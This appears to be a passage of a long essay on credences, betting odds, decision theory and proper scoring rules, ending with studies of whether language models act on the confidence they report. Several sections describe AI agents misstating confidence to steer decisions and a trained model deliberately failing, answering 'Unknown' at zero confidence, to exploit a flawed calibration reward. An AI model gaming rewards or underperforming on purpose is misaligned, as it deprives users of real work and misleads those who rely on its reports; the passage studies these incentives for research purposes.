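| 2/3 | Evidential | 4/5 | Yes |

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proved the results in the last column. Hitchcock's bets exploit the causal halfer. To exploit the evidential thirder, a bookie offers her an even $15 bet on heads on Sunday, and then at each waking offers her a ticket for $20 that pays $25 if the coin landed tails. After heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and after tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she loses $5 overall in either case.

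An observer who sees Beauty pay up to 2/3 therefore can't tell whether her credence in tails is 2/3 or 1/2 without knowing which decision theory she follows.

Losing money also doesn't necessarily show that Beauty has the wrong credence. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz (2008) defends the halfer who follows causal decision theory. Suppose that at each waking she can pay $40 for a ticket that returns $100 on heads. Whatever she does on the other day, buying now improves her expected result by ½ · $60 − ½ · $40 = $10. But if she buys every time, her expected result is ½ · $60 − ½ · $80 = −$10. Schwarz compares her to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a clone, where each player does better by defecting but both would do better if neither did. On this view her beliefs are fine, and she expects to lose money because she can't control what she does at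 the other waking. If she could choose a policy on Sunday and be sure of following it, she would refuse the tickets without changing any credence.

The evidential halfer can also be led into a sure loss in at least one version of the problem. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, imagines that Beauty always wakes on both days and, again, does not remember Monday on Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or whichever of white and black was not used on Monday. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she buys every ticket, she loses 2 however the coins land.

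Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders should agree that her credence in "not grey" is now 2/3, because the number of wakings no longer depends on a coin. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at (2/3) · 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys it in the white room, she would also buy it in a black one. She expects to gain 18 over the two days if Tuesday's room is not grey and to lose 24 if it is. Her expected gain is (2/3) · 18 − (1/3) · 24 = 4, so she buys. According to Conitzer, her mistake is to count the winning purchases in a black room but not the losing ones, because being in a white room has already ruled those out.

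Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) also shows that when winnings add up across wakings, a causal thirder always maximises her expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The betting arguments thus favour combining a credence of 2/3 in tails with causal decision theory. For an agent who accepts both, fair odds in Sleeping Beauty match credences. They differ only for evidential decision theorists, whose credences still justify their prices when a win counts double: 2/3 for a credence of 1/2, and 4/5 for a credence of 2/3.

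Scoring Beauty's reports instead of her bets leads to the same dispute. Suppose she reports a probability q for tails at each waking and receives a Brier penalty of q² after heads or (1 − q)² after tails. If the penalties add up, her expected total is

½ · q² + ½ · 2(1 − q)²

which is lowest at q = 2/3. If the researchers average the penalties within each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the best report is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should care about the total and evidential ones about the average. Calibration has the same ambiguity, since tails precedes two thirds of her wakings but occurs in half of the experiments. A listener who knows which of these frequencies a report refers to can work out the other, so Beauty can be perfectly informative without resolving the philosophical question.

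### Three players and one bet

Odds and credences can also diverge when several agents share a decision. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe three players who want to maximise their group's winnings. Each receives a white or black hat at random in the dark. The probability that both colours appear is 3/4, so any player should be willing to pay $3 for a ticket that returns $4 if they do.

When the lights come on, each player can see the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour. She knows the colours are mixed only if her own hat is different, so her credence that they are mixed falls to 1/2. The bookie now offers to buy a $4 ticket on mixed colours from one player for $2. If anyone whose credence is 1/2 will sell, the bookie makes a certain profit of $1, because he sold the same kind of ticket earlier for $3.

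But a player who sees two matching hats should not volunteer to sell. Call her Alice, and suppose the others would volunteer in her position. If the colours are mixed, she is the only volunteer, so her sale goes through and the group loses $2. If all three hats match, all three players volunteer, and the bookie picks her with probability 1/3. Given that her sale goes through, the probability that the colours are mixed is therefore

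(1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + ⅓ · ½) = 3/4

and the ticket is worth $3, not $2. If the others would not volunteer, her sale is certain to go through and is merely fair. The only stable rule that all three can follow is not to sell.

As with the hallucination, the odds match a credence once we describe the bet correctly. Alice's credence in mixed colours is 1/2, but a sale that goes through only if the bookie picks her is a different bet from one on mixed colours alone. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, stresses that in this case, as in Sleeping Beauty, identical reasoning from several positions leads to a single joint decision.

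If the bookie raises his price to $8/3, it is no longer stable for everyone to refuse, because a lone volunteer would expect to gain ½ · $8/3 − ½ · $4/3 = $2/3 for the group. If the players can't talk beforehand, each one who sees matching hats should volunteer with a probability of about 0.29. Before the lights come on, the second bet is then worth about 14 cents to the group. It would be worth 33 cents if the players had agreed that only Alice would ever volunteer, and it would lose 33 cents on average if every player who saw matching hats volunteered. The expected values of these three policies differ by up to 67 cents, although a player who sees matching hats has the same credence of 1/2 under all of them.

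Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that truthful reporting may not serve a group's interests. In their example, members of an expedition vote on whether a forest contains okapis, which are hard to spot but easy to recognise. A member who saw none should sometimes vote yes, because her vote matters only if many others have voted yes, and those members probably did see one.

This is right about votes, which are actions as well as reports. But it doesn't follow that anyone should misstate a credence if the group hears the credences before acting. In the hats case, honest reports would reveal whether the colours are mixed. If they are, two players see both colours and report 1, while the third reports 1/2. If all the hats match, all three report 1/2. The group could therefore choose to sell its ticket only when it was certain to win.

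### Choosing a policy without settling a credence

In the cases so far, the agent has a credence and the difficulty is how to bet on it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who can choose well without a credence about which junction he is at. His road has two junctions that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

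If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He can work this out before he sets off, without using a credence about which junction he is at.

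Relying on such a credence can leave the driver worse off. Suppose he had planned to continue at every junction. When he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, compared with 1 for driving on. But he would reason the same way at the first junction, so he would leave there and get 0 instead of 1.

Suppose instead that he follows the best policy, and a passenger asks how likely it is that this is the first junction. In 900 trips he would reach the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times, so a thirder would say 900/1500 = 3/5. A halfer would note that 300 trips end at the first junction and 600 include both, split the probability of the longer trips equally between the two junctions, and say 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 2/3. He has to choose the policy before he can calculate either credence, because both depend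 on it. If he always continued, for example, he would be at each junction equally often.

If the driver has a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first junction, and assumes that he follows the policy at the other junction, leaving and continuing are each worth 1.6. This credence is consistent with the policy but doesn't determine it, because an indifferent driver has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than any other. With a credence of 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3, so a causal decision theorist would abandon the policy and drive on every time, for a payoff of 1.

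Policy and credence really are separate here, because the driver's choice is compatible with a report of 3/5, a report of 2/3 or an honest "I haven't worked it out". In the cases of the forged notes, the hallucination and the hats, an observer with a better description of the bet can recover the agent's credence from its odds.

### Anthropic and updateless decision theory

Armstrong (2011) extends this approach to Beauty and similar cases in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He asks which price she would want on Sunday for all her later wakings, rather than what she should believe when she wakes. If she cares about her total winnings, buying at price x has an expected value of ½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x = 1 − (3/2)x, and she should pay up to 2/3. If she treats each waking as a separate person and cares about their average welfare, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,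 and she should pay only up to 1/2. If she cares only about her present self, she may pay either price, depending on what she counts as herself. Halfers and thirders can therefore agree about what Beauty should pay once they know what she values.

This argument assumes that Beauty can commit to a policy on Sunday and will stick to it. Armstrong also covers agents who aren't identical. These agents look for shared beliefs about how their choices are connected, such as "we will both accept this offer or both refuse it", that will come true if they all hold them. They then choose the best policy on that assumption. If they can divide the gains in more than one way, they must also agree on how to share them.

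With Armstrong's method, Beauty can choose a price without a credence about the coin at each waking. His conclusion that probability is the wrong tool for situations like hers goes too far, because someone may still ask her how likely tails is, perhaps to make a different decision.

He describes his theory as a special case of updateless decision theory, which grew out of a post that Wei Dai published in August 2009, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagined a computer program that has access to its own source code and to a record of everything it remembers and perceives, and must choose an output. The obvious method is to update on the record and then pick the best act. An updateless agent instead evaluates whole policies, each of which assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

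EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest value, and when it receives an input, it looks up what that policy prescribes.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent's action can differ sharply from what its credence alone would suggest. Vladimir Nesov introduced the case in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 after tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. It should still report a credence of 1 that the coin landed tails.

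An observer who knew only this report and the payoffs still available would see a mismatch between what the agent reports and what it does, because the agent gives up $100 and is certain to get nothing for it. The two really are separate, since the agent chooses using probabilities from before the toss and reports its credence after it. It is much less clear whether paying is rational. Before the toss, a causal decision theorist would have been glad to commit to paying, but afterwards would keep the money. Someone who thinks paying is irrational can still accept that an agent might follow a policy of paying while reporting its evidence honestly.

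Updateless theories let an agent act without settling what to believe now, but the agent still needs a prior, the set of probabilities it starts with before it takes its evidence into account. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, describes the best policy as the one that does best across a prior over possible histories of the world. Beauty and the driver get their priors from the description of the problem. Which policy is best depends on the prior. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying would lose $49.50 on average if the coin had only a 1 in 200 chance of landing heads. The agent also needs a utility function, as Armstrong's different prices for Beauty show.

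### Credences about one's own choices

To choose between policies, an agent has to consider what would happen if it followed each of them. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent making this choice can't also have credences about which policy it will choose.

One argument for this view comes from betting. Suppose someone is deciding whether to cycle to work and has a credence of 0.6 that she will. If her credence set her betting price, she would pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if she cycles. But once she has the ticket, she can collect the dollar by cycling, so she should be willing to pay 95 cents if she has no strong preference about whether to cycle.

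Alan Hájek replied in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" that such difficulties show the limits of bets as a measure of credence, not that the credence doesn't exist. His reply is convincing because bets are unreliable in the same way even when nobody is deliberating. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention a smoker who doubts that he can quit but becomes more confident once he has staked a large sum on it. Rees describes a bet that one has made no bets in the last five minutes and will make none in the next five. Nobody can win this bet, so no odds would make it worth accepting, yet one might have any credence about whether one will bet. These bets are mis-specified too, since accepting them changes what they are supposed to measure.

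Levi also had an argument that doesn't depend on betting. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and can see that one option is worse, it must be certain that it won't take that option, so the option no longer seems open to it. This is a good reason not to treat one's choice as settled while still making it. But people know that they are sometimes weak-willed or careless, so they can have a credence between 0 and 1 about what they will choose. A friend who knows the cyclist's habits could reasonably have a credence of 0.6 that she will cycle, and so could the cyclist, since she still knows her own habits while deliberating.

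An agent's forecast of its own success depends partly on its credences about its own choices. Suppose a programmer has a credence of 0.9 that she will keep working on a bug all day, and a credence of 0.5 that she would fix it if she did. If she has no chance of fixing it otherwise, she should report a 0.45 probability of fixing it. Firmly deciding to keep going can justify raising the report to 0.5, but her commitment to the work doesn't justify going higher.

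## Whether an agent that also acts can be rewarded for honest credences

A programmer who thinks she has a 0.45 chance of fixing a bug may tell her manager 0.7, because managers like confident programmers. The manager could remove this temptation by paying her for accuracy. Let p be her credence that she will fix the bug and c the confidence she reports. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is

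p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.45 would raise her expected penalty from 0.2475 to 0.31.

Not every penalty for error has this property. If the manager charged her the distance between her report and the result, her expected penalty would be 0.45(1 − c) + 0.55c = 0.45 + 0.1c, which she would minimize by reporting 0. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee, such as always paying an expert $5, gives him no reason to lie but also no reason to be accurate. The Brier score avoids both problems because it is strictly proper.

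The second term, p(1 − p), depends on p but not on what the programmer reports, and someone who acts can often change p. Discussions of scoring rules usually avoid this problem by assuming that the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, when he stipulated that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event.

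### A stake in the outcome

An agent that acts usually gains something if it succeeds, but this alone need not distort its report. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the programmer, a bonus for fixing the bug adds the same amount to her expected total whatever she reports. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) confirms this for scoring rules and two other ways of eliciting probabilities. If the agent is risk-averse, however, the prospect of a gain can distort its report.

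Suppose a contractor will have $100,000 if her project succeeds and $50,000 if it fails, and the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth. A dollar is then worth twice as much to her after a failure. Her credence in success is 0.8, and a client offers her $100 for a forecast, less $100 times the Brier penalty. Because the payment is small compared with her wealth, she does best when

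0.8 · 1 · (1 − c) = 0.2 · 2 · c

which gives c = 2/3. An honest report would earn her $96 after success and $36 after failure. Reporting 2/3 earns about $89 and $56, so she gives up $7 when she is rich for $20 when she is poor. Her expected payment falls from $84 to about $82, and she regards the difference as the price of insurance. The ice-cream seller who paid 50 cents for a bet on rain was weighting his credence in the same way.

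De Finetti hoped that small payments would make such effects negligible. *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (Kadane and Winkler, 1987) shows that this works only if the expert's fortune, apart from the payment, doesn't depend on the event. The contractor's fortune does depend on it, and she would still report 2/3 if the client offered $1 instead of $100.

Even without a stake in the event, a risk-averse person may misreport her credence when the payments are large. A report of 1/2 guarantees the same payment whatever happens, so she shifts her report towards 1/2. If the contractor had no money except the $100 payment, she would report about 0.70 for a credence of 0.8. One remedy is to pay in chances to win a fixed prize, which leaves no intermediate payment for her to prefer. But this works only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event occurs. It isn't for the contractor,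 who would treat a small bet on her own success as equivalent to a lottery with a 2/3 chance of winning.

These effects also appear in practice. *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010) combines theory with an experiment in which the researchers raised the payments, gave people a financial stake in the event, or let them hedge with a second action. It reports that these changes distorted people's stated beliefs in complex ways.

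For a language model trained to maximise its expected total reward, a point is worth the same after success as after failure, so in theory it has no reason to hedge. The trainer can accidentally create a reason by capping the total reward at what a correct answer earns by itself. A bonus for an accurate forecast would then matter only after a wrong answer, so the model should always report a 0% chance of being correct.

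### Reports that steer a decision

Even someone indifferent to risk may misreport if another person will act on the report. Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 for choosing between options. Experts take turns forecasting what would happen under each option, and each earns the amount by which their forecast improves on the previous one. The decision maker then takes the option with the best final forecast and cancels the payments for forecasts about the other options, since no one will learn how those would have turned out.

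Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this rewards lying. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives solar energy a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he is honest, the company invests in wind and he earns nothing, because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he instead claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and he is paid for improving the solar forecast. He can expect to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9, counting the squared errors for both profit and loss. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

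Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can make honesty strictly best only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen. The company must also divide each score by the probability with which it took that option. Suppose it takes the apparently better option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The company now tries solar one time in ten, but an honest expert's score for it counts ten times as much, so he expects to earn 2/9 on it. By lying about wind he would lose 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, which is more than the 2/9 he earns on solar. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each test. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

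To get honest forecasts, the company sometimes takes an option it believes is worse. It can do this as rarely as it likes, but if it takes an option only one time in a thousand, it has to make the scores for forecasts about that option a thousand times as large.

A client who always follows the expert's recommendation can't use this method. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that applying the Brier score to his forecast for the option he recommends can favor a bad recommendation. If he forecasts honestly, an option with an even chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.25, while one that is certain to fail has a penalty of 0, so he should recommend the certain failure.

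They then characterise the rules that never reward a bad recommendation. Such a rule in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the client's project. A simple version pays

m · y − m²/2

where m is the expected utility he reports for his recommendation and y is the utility the client actually gets. He is buying m shares at a price that starts at zero and rises with each one, so he should stop when the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth. If the best option has an expected utility of 10, he reports 10 and expects to earn 100 − 50 = 50. Recommending an option worth 8 would earn him at most 32.

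The client learns less this way than from a forecast of every option. Rules of this kind can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about the recommended option's expected utility. He could, for instance, misstate how variable its results are without penalty. When an attempt can only succeed or fail, though, the expected utility determines the probability of success, so the client can still elicit an agent's confidence in a single attempt.

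Experts may also have their own reasons to care which option the client chooses. Craig Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), designs payments that compensate an expert when his honest forecast leads to a decision he dislikes. To set these payments, the client has to know how much the expert dislikes that decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. A forecaster who steers the client towards a predictable option then gains little, since the option is just as predictable for his rivals. This depends on the forecasters not colluding, which may be hard to ensure when they are copies of one model.

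### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the result directly. Suppose a team leader announces how likely her project is to finish on time. If she says 0.6, the probability is 0.6. But the team works harder for a confident leader, and every 10 points she adds to her forecast add 5 points to the real probability. When she announces c, the probability is therefore

q = 0.3 + 0.5c

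Only 0.6 is an honest announcement, in the sense that it matches what she believes once she has made it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point. But the leader's expected Brier penalty is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.3 − 0.1c

so she does best to announce that success is certain. The real probability becomes 0.8, and her expected penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.20. She accepts some inaccuracy because her overconfidence makes the outcome easier to predict. If the team responded less strongly, with 2 points for every 10, she would announce about 0.63 when the real probability was 0.61.

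In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the formula used for readers' responses, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be honest, because it would match the probability of a run after publication. But the AI would minimize its expected Brier penalty by declaring a run certain, which would make the real probability about 95%, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

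Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases of this kind, even when there is exactly one honest report, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best report is almost never honest. For questions with two outcomes, a rule can keep the error as small as desired if a limit on the forecast's influence is known, but it must punish the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 randomly generated toy cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best report under the Brier score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, but this figure is weak evidence of how large the error would be for real forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class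 of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no predictions with audits.

How the forecaster learns matters more than the choice among proper scoring rules. Suppose the leader ignores her own influence and each time announces the success rate that followed her last announcement. Starting from 1, she would announce 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and approach 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods work like this. They hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, and so lead to honest reports. Which honest report they reach can depend on where they start. In the bank's case, a forecaster would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above.

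More simply, the leader can give her forecast to someone outside the team without telling the team what it is. She can still encourage them, but her forecast no longer affects the project, so the ordinary argument for honesty applies again.

### Failing on purpose

An agent that chooses the answer it will be scored on can make the outcome predictable by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Its stated confidence is then honest and perfectly calibrated, but the answer is useless.

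Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards encourage this. A language model answers a question and states a confidence c. It earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

E(c, p) = p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c)

They ask for three things:

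- *Interpretability*: f(c) rises with c and g(c) falls, so confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong.
- *Proper scoring*: whatever p is, the expected reward is highest at c = p.
- *Best effort*: the expected reward from an honest report, E(p, p), rises with p.

A weaker version of these conditions allows ties, so that f(c), for example, need only never fall. Their first theorem says that a pair of rewards meets the weaker version if and only if there is a function h such that

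f′(c) = (c − 1) · h(c) and g′(c) = c · h(c)

where h(c) is never positive, and f(c) is at least as large as g(c) as c approaches 0. If h(c) is always negative, the pair meets the strict version too.

The equations come from proper scoring. If the honest report is best, a tiny change in c from p can't improve the expected reward, so p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0, which fixes the ratio of the two slopes. The same equation makes the slope of E(p, p) equal to f(p) − g(p). Becoming more accurate therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls with confidence, this only needs checking at the lowest confidence.

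The Brier score alone fails the check. A right answer given with a confidence of 0 has a penalty of 1, and a wrong one has no penalty. An honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), so a sure failure, at 0, beats an even chance of success, at −0.25. Adding 1 for a correct answer makes the two rewards equal at zero confidence, and the expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises all the way from 0 to 1. But if the trainer gives the Brier score twice the weight, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), and a model whose chance of being right is below one half does better to fail.

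| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus twice the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Correctness plus the Brier score comes to 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is twice the payment in the share scheme when a right answer is worth 1 to the client and a wrong one 0. Both problems have the same solution because a model that picks its own answer is also an expert recommending an option.

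The choice between answering and abstaining also shows why the combination works. Suppose that after the model states its confidence c, the trainer draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If c is at least t, the answer counts, and the model gets 2(1 − t) if it is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. Otherwise it gets nothing. If the model believes its answer is right with probability p, the expected reward for an answer that counts is 2(p − t). The model therefore does best if its answer counts exactly when p is at least t, and stating p ensures this. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards meeting the weaker conditions is a weighted average of the rewards from such choices, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and a fixed amount, no larger, for a wrong one.

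They then trained three small open models to test whether models find the loophole in practice. The table gives the accuracy of one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on difficult mathematics questions from two collections and on questions about supplied texts, some of which they had removed. The logarithmic score in the fourth row gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With that reward, a model should in theory fail on purpose whenever its chance of answering correctly is below about 0.65.

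| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Texts removed, easy | Texts removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

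With no reward for correctness, the model stopped giving any correct answers. With the two badly weighted combinations, it gave up more often on hard questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On the questions with missing texts, doubling the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth for easy questions and by more than half for hard ones. Some of the model's replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, the model gave up on questions it could have got right two times in five, though a user might still prefer "Unknown" to a wrong guess.

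The hard BigMath questions are an exception. The model was right on fewer than a third of them, so under the doubled Brier score it would usually have earned more reward by failing deliberately, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Training therefore doesn't always produce deliberate failure when the reward favors it, and a developer could test a flawed reward on one set of questions, find no problem, and then lose much of the model's ability on another. Reducing the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19 prevented the collapse on every dataset. With that weight, a model could in theory still earn more by failing, but only on questions where its chance of being right was below about 1.3%.

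Rewards that meet all three conditions can still differ in how much they penalize each kind of error. The Brier score penalizes overstating p by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. Another of the rewards Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At p = 0.7, overstating by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.05. This makes no difference to an agent that knows p and reports it, but a model that is still learning to estimate p has reason to err toward understating it. The models they trained with such rewards tended to be less confident.

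### What separate rewards can secure

In all these combinations, whether the model should give up right answers for a better forecast depends on the weights. Rewarding the report separately removes that trade-off. If only correctness shapes the answer, and only the Brier score shapes the report on that answer, the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer. Its honest confidence is then the best report, however heavily the trainer weights the Brier score.

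Separating the rewards for acting and forecasting works only if the agent also chooses its actions and forecasts separately. Suppose an employer pays a programmer $100 for fixing a bug and, from a different budget, $200 for her forecast of whether she will fix it, less $200 times the Brier penalty. Her chance of fixing it is 0.4. If she tries and forecasts honestly, she expects $40 + $152 = $192. If she forecasts failure and deliberately leaves the bug unfixed, she gets $200. Using separate budgets doesn't help, because she cares about her total pay. A training algorithm, unlike the employer, can separate the two choices by using each reward to adjust only the corresponding part of the output, and some systems are trained this way. But a model that had learned to pursue a high total score would have the same incentive as the programmer to fail deliberately.

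The timing of the report also matters. Stating a confidence in an answer that is already final can't change whether it is right. But a forecast the agent makes before starting work can affect the outcome if the agent or its colleagues read it, even when the forecast is rewarded separately.

The agent does best by reporting the probability that the grader will accept its answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right. If the grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of wrong ones, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in its answer should report 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A user who wants to know whether the answer is right will find the agent overconfident, even though 0.6 is the best report under this reward.

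Even with separate rewards for reports and actions, the trainer can't score predictions about options that nobody tries. Suppose a user lets an agent attempt a repair only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that cares only about its Brier score does better to report 0.79 than 0.9, because the user then cancels the repair and the agent avoids an expected penalty of 0.09. If the trainer adds a point for each successful repair, the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence instead. With a credence of 0.6, it expects to earn 0.32 by claiming 0.8 and nothing by reporting 0.6, since the user would cancel the repair.

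The method of Chen and colleagues solves this. If the user goes ahead with a random tenth of the repairs that fall below the threshold, and the trainer multiplies the penalties for those repairs by ten, the agent with a credence of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.102 for reporting 0.79 and 0.09 for truthfully reporting 0.9. The user must be willing to let the agent try some repairs that it has honestly advised against. That is easy to accept when the repair is a draft that someone can throw away, but much harder when a failed attempt would delete the user's data.

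## Whether language models act on the confidence they report

A user who lets an agent attempt a repair only when it reports at least 0.8 confidence is applying the threshold rule for the agent. The agent could also apply the rule itself by weighing its credence against how bad a mistake would be. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models do this, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that models ignore the confidence they state, while others found that a single underlying belief explains most of what a capable model does.

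### Penalties and thresholds

Wang and colleagues gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is extremely hard; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.99.

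The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, but an honest report of confidence shouldn't depend on the penalty. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use their confidence in deciding and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

To measure what the models lost by not acting on their stated confidence, the researchers calculated the score each would have had if it had answered only when that confidence reached the threshold. The table gives results for six models on HLE at penalties of 10 or more. Dividing the scores by 1 + λ makes them comparable across penalties.

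| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from own decisions | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

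On HLE, the rule improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining. Most of the gain therefore came from abstaining more, so it is weak evidence that the reports distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPQA Diamond provides better evidence. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5-mini scored 0.252 by answering nearly everything and 0.320 under the rule, so its reports were useful. On GSM8K, the rule changed little and slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, from 0.434 to 0.425. That model's stated confidence averaged only 0.81 on questions it nearly always got right, so the rule made it abstain when it should have answered.

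A model can also score well on consistency by being overconfident. Qwen3-Next Thinking had an expected calibration error of 0.82 on Humanity's Last Exam, yet about half its decisions fitted the rule because it often stated a confidence high enough to justify answering. GPT-5-nano answered almost as often but stated more doubt, so fewer of its decisions fitted. Training models only to reduce the mismatch between stated confidence and action might therefore raise their stated confidence without improving their decisions.

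Other models abstain readily when the prompt encourages it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers then added abstaining as a fifth option, warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

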